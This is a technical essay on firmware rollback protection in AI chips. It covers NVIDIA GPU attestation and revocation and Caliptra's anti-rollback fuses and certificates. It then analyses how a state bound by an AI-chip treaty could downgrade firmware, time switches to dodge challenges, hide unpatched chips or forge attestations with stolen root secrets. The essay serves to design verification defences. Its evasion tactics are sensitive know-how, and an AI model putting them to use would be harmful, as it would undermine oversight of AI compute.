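The work of updating is a weak reason for a verifier to wait long before requiring the new firmware. According to NVIDIA's *Version 25.12.2* release notes, updating the GPU tray takes about 12 minutes when its components update in parallel, starting from release 25.10.1. Operators also need to test the release and move customers' work off the server, which takes longer, but Intel's default gives them a year.

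### What a GPU attestation covers

GPU attestation starts with a nonce from the verifier. The driver, which runs on the server's CPU, passes it to the GPU, and firmware there returns a signed set of measurements. The verifier checks the signature, the certificates behind it and their revocation status. According to a user's summary in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the final step is to compare the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values, one set for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the card's own startup firmware.

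NVIDIA publishes the reference values as signed files, one for each release. IETF's *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API* page shows separate entries for particular driver, VBIOS, network card and switch versions. The verifier looks up the file for the version the GPU reports. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the list of results that NVIDIA's verification software can return, includes whether the file's version matches the reported one.

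This lookup does not stop a downgrade by itself. Suppose NVIDIA finds a flaw in VBIOS release 7 and fixes it in release 8. A GPU running release 7 reports that version, the verifier fetches the reference file for it, and every measurement matches. This confirms that the GPU is running a genuine, unmodified copy of the flawed release. To reject release 7, the verifier needs a minimum version in its own policy, or NVIDIA has to withdraw the reference file.

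NVIDIA's attestation claims include the driver and VBIOS versions, so a verifier can set a minimum version for each. But these are ordinary release numbers, such as 550.90.07 for a driver, and a verifier can't tell from them which releases fixed a security flaw.

None of the GPU's attestation claims gives its minimum firmware version, so a GPU whose fuses block the previous VBIOS returns the same claims as one that would still start it. The claims do show whether secure boot is on and whether debugging is enabled, which matters because turning secure boot off or debugging on could also let other code run. AMD's SEV-SNP reports at least list a committed version.

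NVIDIA's manual for the management controller in its switches includes a command that displays the minimum security version of a device's firmware. In the manual's example, a setting for "irreversible" configuration on the external security chips is off. The name suggests that an administrator has to turn it on before making a permanent change, such as raising a minimum. If NVIDIA's GPU boards work the same way, the owner decides when to burn the fuses. A minimum version reported by the management controller is also much weaker evidence than one signed by the GPU, because the owner runs the controller.

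One claim in NVIDIA's list confirms that the firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate matches the one in the report. This suggests a key that depends on a hash of the firmware, as in DICE, but the list doesn't explain how the GPU derives the key or which layers of firmware the identifier covers. The list is also out of date, since the condition for one check names only Ampere and Hopper as valid architectures, although the white paper covers Blackwell.

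### How NVIDIA withdraws a release

Each reference file has a signature and a chain of certificates. NVIDIA can withdraw a file by revoking a certificate in its chain, without changing any GPU. According to NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, a verifier's check of a certificate returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". NVIDIA can also revoke the certificate of a GPU's attestation key, which would be the remedy if someone stole that key.

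A revocation can have the reason "hold". Under the general rules for such certificates, a hold is the only revocation that the issuer can reverse, so NVIDIA can suspend a release while it investigates. The claims then include a warning, and the compatibility matrix has a column for the status of each release's reference values. A hold is much less strict than a fuse because it can be reversed, and because a held release may still be accepted if the verifier's operator treats the warning as advice.

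Version 2 of the claims format used a single true-or-false value to show whether a reference file's certificates were valid, unexpired and unrevoked. Version 3 reports the expiry date, the revocation status and the reason separately, so a verifier can, for example, accept an expired certificate on an old driver but refuse a revoked one.

Version 3 also checks that the revocation answer contains the verifier's own nonce. Without this check, a server's owner could save an answer of "good" from before the withdrawal and replay it, much as a provider could replay Intel's old reference data. The check is harder to apply at sites without an internet connection. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a verifier for these sites, Trust Outpost, which stores reference files and revocation answers locally. A stored answer can't contain a nonce that the verifier chose afterwards, so the verifier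 presumably has to rely on the answer's validity period, and a withdrawn release would still pass until that period ends.

NVIDIA says that the certificates of all the external security chips chain to an NVIDIA root certificate, and that it doesn't support attestation certificates from anyone else. A verifier can set a stricter minimum version than NVIDIA's, but it depends on NVIDIA to identify the chip and publish the correct hashes.

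### Outside research and the CPU's half of the evidence

In 2025, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University tried to reconstruct how confidential computing works on Hopper GPUs. The only open-source part was the driver's kernel module, which they modified for their experiments. They made reasoned guesses about the components they couldn't reach. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a Hopper or Blackwell GPU refuses old firmware, or an examination of its fuses like the one Shen and Qin did on Milan. The lack of published attacks is only weak evidence that the protection works, since it may reflect the price of the chips and how little NVIDIA discloses.

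The GPU's attestation is only half of what a customer needs, because confidential mode relies on a protected virtual machine on the CPU. Intel describes a setup in which its own service checks the virtual machine and NVIDIA's service independently checks the GPU. TEE.fail showed in 2025 that an Intel attestation key can be extracted from the memory bus. Stolen CPU keys also undermine NVIDIA's confidential computing, because the CPU's half of the evidence can be forged even when the GPU is genuine and up to date.

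A downgraded host would have a similar effect. Nertney and Mandakolathur write in one passage that AMD hosts must support SEV and that SEV-SNP is only recommended, but elsewhere they describe the mode as relying on SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. The difference matters because plain SEV uses the permanent endorsement key that researchers extracted from Naples and Rome. A customer who wants any protection against old host firmware therefore needs SEV-SNP or TDX, and even then the owner of a Milan host may have extracted its root secret.

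### The mining limiter of 2021

NVIDIA has tried once before to limit GPUs against their owners' wishes. In February 2021, during a graphics card shortage, it released the consumer GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. NVIDIA wanted to leave more cards for gamers. It said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing the limiter.

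The next month, NVIDIA released a signed beta driver for developers that lifted the limit in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, explaining that it had included code meant for internal development. Owners who had downloaded it kept and shared copies, and their cards still accepted it because the signature was valid.

A minimum driver version would not have helped at first, because this driver was newer than the ones that enforced the limit. NVIDIA would have had to release a still newer driver and make the cards refuse all earlier ones, and miners had no reason to install the new driver. The cards also worked normally without a verifier's approval, so nobody could withhold anything from a card running the wrong driver.

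To fix this, NVIDIA began shipping RTX 3060 cards with new hardware identifiers in May 2021. The leaked beta driver didn't recognise them, so the new cards needed a later driver that had the mining limit. Cards already sold kept the old identifiers and could still mine at full speed with the beta driver.

The case is only a rough guide to data-centre GPUs, since the limiter enforced a marketing decision and no remote party checked it. With attestation, NVIDIA could have revoked the driver's reference values within hours, and any service that checked them would have rejected the card. Any maker that signs both restricted and unrestricted builds, as makers usually do for their own testing, could make the same mistake.

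### Who raises the minimum in Caliptra

Caliptra began in the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre hardware designs. The general specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, is intended for data-centre processors, GPUs, network cards and storage devices. Chip makers are meant to adopt the published circuit design and firmware unchanged.

The CHIPS Alliance anti-rollback specification divides a chip's firmware into groups, each with its own version rules. Two small processors enforce these rules: Caliptra's core and the manufacturer control unit, which runs the chip maker's code.

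| Firmware | Its minimum version | What sets a new minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's own firmware | Same as the newest version started | Rises automatically at startup |
| Control unit's firmware, with the signed list of the chip's other firmware | Same as the newest version started | Rises automatically at startup |
| Optional list of component versions | Can be lower than the running version | A number in the signed list |
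| Individual components, if the maker gives them fuses | Can be lower than the running version | An entry in the signed list |

For the first two groups, Caliptra's core decides and the control unit's boot ROM burns the fuse. The control unit can't set its own policy for them. CHIPS Alliance also gives the control unit's firmware the same number as the signed list that contains it. The chip therefore attests the same number that it compares with the fuse, so whoever signs the release can't give the verifier one number and the fuse check another.

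Caliptra's firmware needs signatures from both the vendor and the device's owner. A chip can store a hash of the owner's key in its fuses, and it then refuses any release that this owner hasn't signed. A cloud company can use this to test each release before it runs in its data centres. An owner can also keep a chip on its current firmware by declining to sign new releases, so the vendor can't raise the chip's minimum firmware version without the owner's cooperation.

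These rules apply when the maker uses the whole Caliptra subsystem. In Caliptra's passive mode, the rest of the chip handles updates. The general specification then requires the chip to support burning fuses in the field and to check that the requester is authorised, but lets the maker design that check. Chips that contain Caliptra can therefore differ in who commits a new minimum version.

### The fuse budget and the off switch

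The general specification requires each counter to reach at least 64. The counters for the signed list and for Caliptra's own firmware each have 128 steps, enough to last more than ten years at one step a month.

Individual components are harder to protect because the signed list has room for 127 of them, and giving each its own fuse slot would take about 4,000 fuses. The anti-rollback specification allows several components to share a slot if the maker always updates them together. A component without a slot still loads, but the chip logs a warning and skips its version check. If the control unit's firmware contains no list of component versions, the chip skips all these checks, and only the version number of the whole signed list protects against old components. A maker that adds the version list in a later release should therefore raise that overall number too, or an owner could return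 to an earlier release without it.

The chip checks firmware versions when an update arrives and again when the new firmware loads. In the first check, the running firmware compares the update's version numbers with the fuses and rejects an old release before installing it. This catches accidental downgrades without a failed restart. An attacker can skip this check by writing directly to the flash memory, but the boot ROM or the control unit still checks the version when the firmware loads.

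Burning a separate fuse stops Caliptra from rejecting old firmware and from raising the minimum allowed version. The fuse exists because some makers prefer to manage old firmware with another chip on the board. CHIPS Alliance says in its anti-rollback specification that makers must never burn this fuse on production devices, and recommends that the boot ROM enforce the rule. The general specification lists the fuse as one that can also be programmed in the field. An attacker who burned it would permanently remove the protection.

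Selling the device doesn't reset the counters. A new owner inherits the old minimum.

### What a Caliptra attestation contains

Caliptra's attestation includes both the version of the running firmware and the minimum version set in the fuses. The boot ROM creates a key for the first updatable firmware, then signs that key's certificate, which lists both numbers.

The boot ROM's signature makes these numbers more trustworthy than AMD's committed version, which updatable firmware writes into the report. Caliptra's boot ROM fills in both numbers before any updatable code runs, and that code can't access the signing key. An attacker who takes over an old release gets a certificate that identifies that release and can't produce a different one.

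The certificate also covers the disable fuse, whether debugging is locked, and the device's lifecycle stage. If the disable fuse is burned, Caliptra records the minimum security version in its measurements as 0. A verifier that checks these fields can refuse a chip whose rollback protection is off, even if it runs the newest firmware.

Caliptra's keys depend on a hash of the firmware, as in DICE. The vendor certifies one permanent identity key at the factory. That key signs a certificate for a second key, which signs one for the firmware's key, and so on up the chain. When the firmware changes, the chip creates the new keys and certificates itself, so the vendor doesn't have to certify a new key for every build. The verifier needs only a list of acceptable hashes or a minimum version.

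The drawback is that, unlike on Milan, newer firmware can't compute older firmware's keys. A system that ties a secret to one of Caliptra's keys therefore has to switch to the new Caliptra firmware without restarting, find out what key the chip will have after the next start, and lock the secret again under that key. If it doesn't do this before it restarts, it loses access to the secret.

The minimum version in the certificate is reliable only if the fuse value reaches Caliptra unchanged. The control unit's boot ROM reads the version fuses at startup and copies them into Caliptra's registers. On the RP2350, Plin's laser attack changed a similar register without altering the fuses behind it. CHIPS Alliance lists this kind of fault as a threat. For the fuses that hold firmware keys, its threat table recommends repeating important decisions, checking fuse values for errors and monitoring the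 chip's environment. For version numbers, it lists only the monitoring, which was not enough on the RP2350. Physical countermeasures are outside the project's scope, so each chip maker has to build its own.

### Updates that leave no trace on other chips

Many data-centre chips can change firmware without restarting, so a bad release can cause damage between two good ones. Suppose a device starts on version 24, moves to version 25, which has a serious flaw, and then moves to version 26, which fixes it. An AMD report would list 24 as the launch version and 26 as the current one, so a verifier could not tell from the report that the device ever ran 25.

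Caliptra keeps two kinds of record to catch this. One holds a hash of the current firmware, and the other holds a cumulative value that the chip recomputes at each update by hashing the old value together with the new firmware's hash. The device also keeps an ordinary log of its updates, which the verifier uses to repeat the hashing. If the result matches the signed cumulative value, the log is complete and in the right order. If version 25 took over the device, it could tamper with some other records in working memory, but it couldn't remove its own entry from the cumulative value.

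Caliptra also counts resets for other parts of the chip. If a component starts on release A, resets once, updates to release B and resets twice more, the cumulative record contains A, A, B, B, B. The verifier can reproduce this record from two log entries and the counter.

The record begins at the last full power cycle, so an owner can hide a week of running version 25 by switching the device off and on again, provided the minimum version still allows the device to start. A verifier therefore has to request attestations often to detect what ran between them.

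### A root secret stolen before delivery

A buyer of second-hand Intel processors had no documented way to recover if someone had copied a key before the sale. Caliptra partly solves this problem by letting the owner add a random value to the fuses after delivery. The chip's permanent identity derives from a root secret that the factory installs, but the chip mixes the owner's value into the second key in its certificate chain. A thief who copied the root secret in transit can still compute the permanent identity key but not the new second key, and the owner accepts only attestations that lead back to the new one.

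The owner has to record the new key over a channel the thief can't interfere with, since the thief could otherwise register their own key. There are also only two slots for the random values, so the second or third owner of a chip may find none left. The feature protects owners from thieves, but it doesn't help a remote verifier who suspects the owner, because the owner adds the random value.

CHIPS Alliance requires the root secret to be stored in fuses that no updatable code can read, with enough protection that physically reading them destroys the chip. It cites the Berlin team's 2021 attack on AMD as an example of what makers should prevent. Shen and Qin later extracted the secret from AMD's Milan processors by writing to fuses they couldn't read. Caliptra's general specification requires authorisation for burning fuses in the field, but its stated reason is to prevent denial of service,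 and it leaves the design to the maker. A maker that protected the secret against reading but not writing could be vulnerable to an attack like Shen and Qin's.

### Finding Caliptra in a shipping chip

The general specification describes the kinds of device that should contain Caliptra but doesn't name any product that does. The forum answer describes Hopper's chain of trust as running through an external security chip and processors on the GPU die, and doesn't mention Caliptra. To find out whether a chip contains Caliptra, a buyer has to ask its maker or look at its certificates. Caliptra's certificates have fixed names that begin with "Caliptra", and the vendor's certificate authority signs the first of them, so a verifier that receives an attestation can recognise the design.

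CHIPS Alliance lets makers use the Caliptra subsystem name only if they use its main parts unchanged. A verifier still can't tell from the name whether the maker burned the disable fuse, gave each component a slot or added defences against voltage faults. The verifier can check the fuse in the certificate but has to ask the maker about the other two.

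## A treaty party that downgrades its own AI chips

A state that holds AI chips under a treaty can tamper with them as freely as a console's owner can tamper with the console, and it has far more money. It may also have reason to reinstall old firmware, because a flaw that the maker has since fixed could let it break an agreed limit unnoticed. The other parties have to judge its conduct from attestations, inspections and whatever their intelligence services find.

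### Proposals that rely on rollback protection

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) contains the proposal that depends most directly on firmware versions. It was written for US export controls and aims to make smuggled or stolen chips useless. A regulator sends each chip a licence, a small signed file that names the chip, has its own licence number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The chip counts its cycles and stops when the allowance runs out. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last just under six days at two billion cycles a second.

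Older firmware has no licence check, so an owner could escape the scheme by reinstalling it. Petrie therefore asks owners to raise the minimum version when they first install the licensing firmware, and manufacturers to raise it in the factory. The regulator should then confirm this by attestation. If the attestation report doesn't already include the minimum version, he hopes the maker can add it as another field.

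He rates rollback protection as highly important and attestation of the minimum firmware version as of medium importance. That order may suit a regulator worried about smugglers. In a treaty the two matter about equally, because a state with a reason not to raise the minimum won't raise it unless somebody can check.

The scheme also competes with rollback protection for fuses. A chip must record which licences it has used, and Petrie suggests doing this in spare fuses, which he guesses may number in the tens or hundreds. If a chip used 100 spare fuses for licences over a five-year life, each licence would have to last about 18 days, and the maker could not use those fuses to raise the minimum firmware version.

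A more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), is meant for agreements between states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which monitors the data going in and out of the AI chip. The guarantee processor can sign statements about the chip's work, such as how much computing was used to train a model, and can also enforce rules. To keep every device current, it could require a firmware update every three months or so and block the AI chip if none arrives. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists rollback protection among this processor's features.

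Their threat model shows why a treaty is harder to enforce than domestic regulation. A company that cheats its regulator has to limit the secret to a few trusted employees, since anyone who knows might report it. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to the effort, and it may have helped design or manufacture the chips, which gives it a chance to plant a weakness. If it broke the treaty openly, it could use thousands of experts.

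Two broader surveys are cautious about relying on the chips alone. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume the opponents are well-resourced states, doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against them, and argue that physical inspections can often fill the gap. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chip (including secure boot), taps on the network between chips, sensors that record things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that states could get around the first three, which are technical, until research has progressed substantially.

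No international agreement on AI chips appears to require rollback protection today. These proposals all concern agreements that states might make later. The US export-control bureau did ask for ideas on technical mechanisms to support its chip rules, which is far short of requiring rollback protection. Some countries' general product-security rules may cover firmware rollback indirectly, but they protect a maker's customers and would not give one state evidence about another state's chips.

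### Two states and one patched flaw

Suppose states A and B agree to declare every AI training run above a certain size. Their data-centre chips keep a signed record of the jobs they run, and each state can challenge the other's chips and check the attestations. Version 7 of the firmware has a flaw that lets an owner leave jobs out of the record. The maker fixes it in version 8, and both states report installing the fix. A then wants to reinstall version 7 on some of its chips so that it can train a model without declaring it.

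If the chips use version-bound keys, so that version 7 cannot sign as version 8, what B can conclude depends on which number the attestation contains.

| What the attestation proves | What B learns | What A can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Running version 8 | The chip was on version 8 when it answered | Restart it on version 7, if the minimum is still 7 |
| Running version 8, minimum 7 | The chip was on version 8 and will still start version 7 | Restart it on version 7 |
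| Running version 8, minimum 8 | The chip will refuse version 7 from now on | Attack the version check or the fuses, or look for a flaw in version 8 |
| Running version 7 | A never updated the chip, or has gone back | Claim an oversight |

Proof of which firmware version a chip is running goes out of date at the next restart, so B has to keep asking for it. Proof of the minimum version set in the chip's fuses stays valid as long as the fuses and the check that reads them work, so B needs it only once per chip for each fix. If A refuses to provide it, B at least knows which chips could still be downgraded.

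Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe this trick in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third flexHEG report. If owners can roll back, one of them can attest to the newest update, then secretly return to the old rules. This weakens a claim in the second report (Petrie and Aarne) that voluntary updates are sufficient if the system only has to attest to how chips are used, because the attestation would show which set of guarantees applied. The claim holds for a statement about a job that ran on sound firmware. But B also wants to know about jobs that A never mentions, and an attestation from another time doesn't cover those.

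The minimum also has to come from code that version 7 can't influence. Caliptra's boot ROM signs such a minimum. AMD's committed version lasts only until a restart, and NVIDIA's published list of GPU claims doesn't include a minimum. If the running firmware supplies the minimum, B should trust it only when version 8 or later signed it.

States may also isolate sensitive data centres from outside networks. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering licences to such sites through a data diode, a link that lets data in but not out. A challenge doesn't work over such a link, because the chip has to send back an answer. A licence can still state the lowest version on which the chip may run, and a chip below that version stops. B would then not need a reply from the chip, but it would have to trust that the flawed version 7 still enforces the licence.

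A could say, as a commercial operator might, that it wants to test version 8 before raising the minimum firmware version. A treaty would have to set a deadline for raising it. Until that deadline, or on chips that can't attest a minimum, B has to detect a downgraded chip while it is running the old firmware.

### What 300 challenges can find

If a share *p* of A's chips runs version 7 and B challenges *n* chips at random, B has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of finding at least one that runs version 7. If 1% of the chips are downgraded and B makes 300 challenges, that chance is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and B finds three downgraded chips on average.

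The formula doesn't depend on the size of the fleet, as long as the fleet is much larger than the sample. The table gives the number of challenges B needs for a 95% chance.

| Share of chips downgraded | Challenges needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If inspectors test a random share of chips, dividing three by that share gives roughly the number of downgraded chips at which they have a 95% chance of testing at least one. Aarne and Petrie's plan for checking factories uses the same reasoning. Testers examine one finished device in a thousand, so if 1,000 devices were compromised, there would be a 63% chance of testing at least one of them.

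Fleet size matters again when B cares about a fixed number of chips. Petrie and Aarne mention that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips over 56 days, so a cluster of 2,000 chips could be worth hiding. In a fleet of 100,000, that is 2% of the chips, and 300 challenges find at least one of them with a probability of 99.8%. In a fleet of a million, it is 0.2%, and the probability falls to 45%. B can raise it back to about 98% by repeating the 300 challenges daily for seven days, which is much shorter than a 56-day training run.

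Random challenges work against a large training run because it needs many chips for a long time. Aarne and Petrie point out that other violations need very few. Getting a powerful model out of the protected system might require only one compromised device. If A downgrades one chip in 100,000, a round of 300 challenges has a 0.3% chance of hitting it, and A may need that chip for only an afternoon. Random challenges are close to useless against violations of this kind, so B should insist on a raised minimum firmware version on every chip.

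If challenges were fully automatic, B could challenge every chip every hour and would not need to sample. Sampling is useful where each challenge interrupts work, where a state limits outside contact with its data centres, or where a person has to inspect the chips on site.

### Switching back before the answer is due

The 95% figure assumes that a downgraded chip stays downgraded until it answers a challenge. Party A could instead restore version 8 when the challenge arrives and then answer truthfully.

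Updating the firmware on a GPU tray, the part of the server that holds its GPUs, takes about 12 minutes according to NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2*. If B allows an hour for an answer, A has time to switch firmware, and B will find nothing however many chips it challenges. The 12 minutes are only a rough guide for the deadline, because they cover an upgrade of the whole tray from one recent release to the next, and NVIDIA doesn't support going back from its newer firmware packages to the older ones. A state that prepared for this might need much less time by replacing one component or keeping both versions ready on the board. A safe deadline would probably be a minute or less.

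Short deadlines produce false alarms because chips break. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's account of training a Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day. Suppose each interruption takes an eight-GPU server offline for a day. About 0.4% of the chips would then be unavailable at any moment, and a round of 300 challenges would reach about one of them on average. Downgrading 1% of the chips would add about three unanswered challenges per round. B couldn't distinguish a downgrade from ordinary failures after a single round, but after ten rounds it would expect about 13 unanswered challenges from an honest fleet and over 40 from a dishonest one. A could hide a smaller downgrade among the failures.

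A can also run old firmware only part of the time. If 1% of its chips run version 7 for six hours a day and B challenges at random moments, the effective share is 0.25%, and a round of 300 challenges has a 53% chance of catching a chip on version 7. If A knows when the challenges will come, the chance is zero.

A restart counter would remove most of this advantage by recording past switches. Suppose the boot ROM raises a monotonic counter each time the chip starts, and every attestation includes the count. The chip attests after start 41. Party A then starts it on version 7 (start 42) and later returns it to version 8 (start 43). The next attestation shows 43, but party B never received one for start 42. B can ask about that gap a month later, so A gains nothing by switching quickly or choosing when to switch.

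A restart counter works only if the boot ROM does the counting, where version 7 can't skip it, and the treaty requires an attestation after every start. The count needs replay-protected storage rather than fuses, because a 255-step fuse counter on a chip that restarts once a day would be full in about eight months. Some gaps in the attested counts will still have innocent causes, such as a server crashing before it attests. Some chips can also change firmware without restarting. A restart counter would miss those changes, but a cumulative record like Caliptra's would catch them.

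Aarne and Petrie propose something similar, a log in which each device records when it was switched on and off. The owner would have to explain to inspectors any period when the device was off. They have physical tampering in mind, but the log would also record any restart needed to change the firmware. Petrie's licences might act as a crude counter as well, because a chip loses the rest of its licence when it powers down. A chip that keeps switching between versions uses up licences faster than other chips.

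B could also rely on equipment that runs none of the chip's firmware. A tray that stops computing for several minutes to change its firmware should draw less power during that time, and the power sensors that Baker and colleagues recommend might detect the drop. Nobody appears to have tested whether such a drop can be distinguished from an ordinary pause between jobs.

### Chips that never received the fix

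A might not need to downgrade anything if it kept some chips on version 7 from the start. Those chips have never run version 8, their minimum version has never risen, and their restart counters contain nothing unusual. If they are missing from the list B samples from, B will never challenge them.

A needs an explanation for their absence. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could claim that some chips were lost in transit when they had gone to a secret data centre. They call this the missing chips problem, and it is hard to solve because some chips really do get lost. They propose a register that lists every chip as it is made, random inspections to check that registered owners still have their chips, and a trusted facility where owners would send failed devices for destruction. If A reports that a chip is stored in a warehouse, B should ask to see it, just as it would for a chip that fails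 to respond.

Firmware deadlines can disable chips that nobody finds. Under the flexHEG scheme, each release has a limited lifetime, and the chip locks when it expires unless the owner installs a newer one. The first releases might last only a month, so that fixes reach every device quickly, and later ones longer. A reserve chip that left the factory with a three-month release would therefore be useless after three months, provided the lifetime keeps running while the chip is in storage. It does if the device has a battery-backed real-time clock. Petrie and Aarne also consider counting clock cycles instead, but warn that an owner could then save up operating time by leaving the chip unused, so a reserve of such chips would keep its full allowance for years. Chips made before the scheme have no deadline, and B can deal with them only by finding them.

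Even a deadline that works perfectly gives A a grace period. If licences last three months and A renewed its own the day before the flaw became known, its chips can run version 7 for nearly 90 days, longer than DeepSeek's training run. Intel's default for servers, a year, would be far too long here. Shorter licences reduce the grace period but give operators more work and more ways for an innocent data centre to stop running.

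Rollback protection also creates an incentive to wait. Aarne and Petrie observe that if nobody can go back, a state may quietly delay its own update until the others have installed theirs, leaving it the only one still able to break the new rules. The two states could limit this by updating in stages. If each raises the minimum firmware version on a tenth of its chips and waits for the other's attestations before starting the next tenth, the gap between them never exceeds a tenth of their chips.

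### Forged answers from a stolen root secret

If A extracts the root secret from one of its chips, it can compute that chip's version-8 key on an ordinary computer. The computer can then answer B's challenges within a second, reporting version 8, a minimum version of 8 and an unbroken series of restarts, while the chip trains a model on version 7. B can't detect this with remote challenges, however many it sends, or prevent it by raising the minimum version.

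Researchers have twice done such an extraction on AMD's Milan processors. Nobody appears to have published one from NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, but a state that managed it would keep quiet. B can at least force A to repeat the extraction for each registered chip it wants to hide, by accepting answers only from chips on the register. The ion-beam attack on the RP2350 costs 10,000 to 14,000 dollars per chip, which would come to 20 to 28 million dollars for 2,000 chips. The attack would probably cost more per chip on a large processor, and it ruins some of the chips. A software attack like the one on Milan would cost almost nothing per chip once A had worked it out.

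Inspectors can get past a forged answer by testing the chip directly. They would have to pick the machine themselves, remove the board and challenge the chip on their own equipment, since A controls the server around it and could substitute answers from its own computer. A chip with version 7 on its board would then sign with the version-7 key. The arithmetic is the same as for remote challenges. A team testing 20 chips a day needs three working weeks for a sample of 300, and A must not be able to touch the remaining machines during that time. Otherwise it would restore version 8 throughout the building while the inspectors were still testing the first rack.

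Cameras, seals and enclosures around the chips can protect the machines between visits. Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident one shows afterwards that somebody opened it, which is enough if the treaty only needs to detect cheating. A tamper-responsive one destroys the keys, or the chip itself, as soon as it detects an intrusion. A treaty needs this kind if the chip must keep enforcing rules that its owner has openly renounced. A third possibility is to derive the chip's key from physical properties of the enclosure, such as the electrical characteristics of a mesh in its walls. Cutting through the mesh changes those properties and so destroys the key.

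They don't claim that today's enclosures would stop a state. Only four devices on the market had the highest rating under the US standard for cryptographic hardware, and researchers had broken an older product from one of the makers. They expect that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. That cost matters because opening one enclosure unnoticed is much easier than opening 2,000. Repairs weaken the protection further. A large cluster has nearly nine interruptions a day, so technicians constantly have reasons to open machines, and a state could disguise an extraction as maintenance. Designers could seal in spare chips so that a few failures don't require repairs.

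An enclosure also doesn't stop software attacks. If A can reinstall flawed firmware over the network and use it to reach the root secret, as researchers did on Milan, the seals stay intact. B needs both the enclosure and the minimum version because they protect against different attacks.

A downgrade may be easier to detect through the people involved than through the chips. Restoring old firmware on 2,000 machines and keeping it off the records takes engineers and managers. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes are relatively ready for use, but their effect depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen's falsified emissions tests, in which dozens of employees took part.

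### Who may raise the minimum

B's best evidence is that the minimum firmware version on A's chips has risen, so someone must have the power to raise it. Whoever has that power could also use it to disable a rival's chips. If B alone could sign a new minimum, it could set A's to version 200, a release that doesn't exist, and A's chips would never start again. B could do almost the same by refusing to issue licences. A state is unlikely to run its economy or its army on chips that a rival could disable.

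The usual proposal is joint signing. Petrie and Aarne propose that a device accept an update only if *k* out of *n* named parties have signed it. Petrie's earlier licensing paper suggests having several regulators, so that a thief who steals one regulator's key can't issue licences. Baker and colleagues likewise want several parties to approve any enforcement action. The choice of *k* determines which parties can force or prevent a change.

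| Signatures required | Who can raise the minimum | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | Either state | Only both together |
| 2 of 2 | Only both together | Either state |
| 2 of 3 | Any two states | Any two states |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three together | Any one state |

Requiring both rivals to sign ("2 of 2") removes the threat of a remote shutdown through a false minimum version. It also helps against a state that controls the chip's maker. Instead of reinstalling version 7, such a state could have the maker sign the old code again as version 9, which would pass every fuse check. Under "2 of 2", B's engineers can examine version 9 before B signs it.

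But under joint signing, if A has learned to exploit version 7, it can refuse to sign version 8, complain about some detail, and keep using the flaw without downgrading a chip. Aarne and Petrie consider a worse case, in which releases expire. A state that can bypass the mechanism on its own chips refuses to sign anything, and everyone else's chips lock. They suggest that extending the current release could require fewer signatures. But A could then agree to version 8, secretly sign an extension for version 7, and keep some data centres on version 7. Those chips could not detect that version 8 existed.

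Requiring a majority for extensions helps only if there are more than two parties, and if there are three, two can pressure the third. Another remedy is to keep each state's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so a secret extension would leave a gap or conflict in the sequence. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

Some of the danger disappears if a chip refuses to raise its minimum above the version it is already running, no matter who signed the request. A false minimum of 200 would then have no effect. PSA Certified has a similar rule for ordinary devices, which is never to set the minimum above the newest available image. With this limit on the chip, each state could safely accept the other's requests to raise the minimum on chips that already run version 8, and only new releases would need joint signing.

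The cap doesn't force anyone to install version 8. For that, a treaty needs expiry dates or licences, and any deadline that can push an unwilling owner off old firmware can also stop that owner's chips. A softer deadline might let an expired chip fall back to a restricted mode that allows only small jobs. The flexHEG reports call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. For rollback, this amounts to old firmware that the chip must always accept. Petrie and Aarne concede that nobody could patch a flaw in it without the users' cooperation, so A would need only one such flaw, and no minimum version could ever retire the ruleset.

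If neither side trusts the other's hardware, Aarne and Petrie suggest putting two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and requiring their outputs to match. Each processor could store its own copy of the minimum firmware version, so A would have to defeat B's processor to restore version 7. But the device locks when the two disagree, so a hidden fault in B's processor would again let B stop A's chips.

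The alternative is to have no forced updates. The chips attest their running and minimum versions, and if A misses the agreed date, B responds by political means or by dropping its own restrictions. Aarne and Petrie compare this with built-in rules in a simple model, which gives continued cooperation a value of 1 and both a lost race and a catastrophe a value of 0. Cheating is worthwhile only when *W* × (1 − *d*) × *q* is greater than 1, where *W* is the value a state places on winning an AI race, *d* is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the probability that the first state to break the agreement wins. With *W* at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, *q* must exceed 74%. If B notices quickly and responds at once, *q* should stay close to 50%.

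The result depends heavily on the values assigned to the outcomes. If a state values winning at 2, a 56% chance is enough, and a few months on version 7 might provide it. The model also assumes that a state considers losing to its rival as bad as a catastrophe, which probably makes cheating look less attractive than it is.

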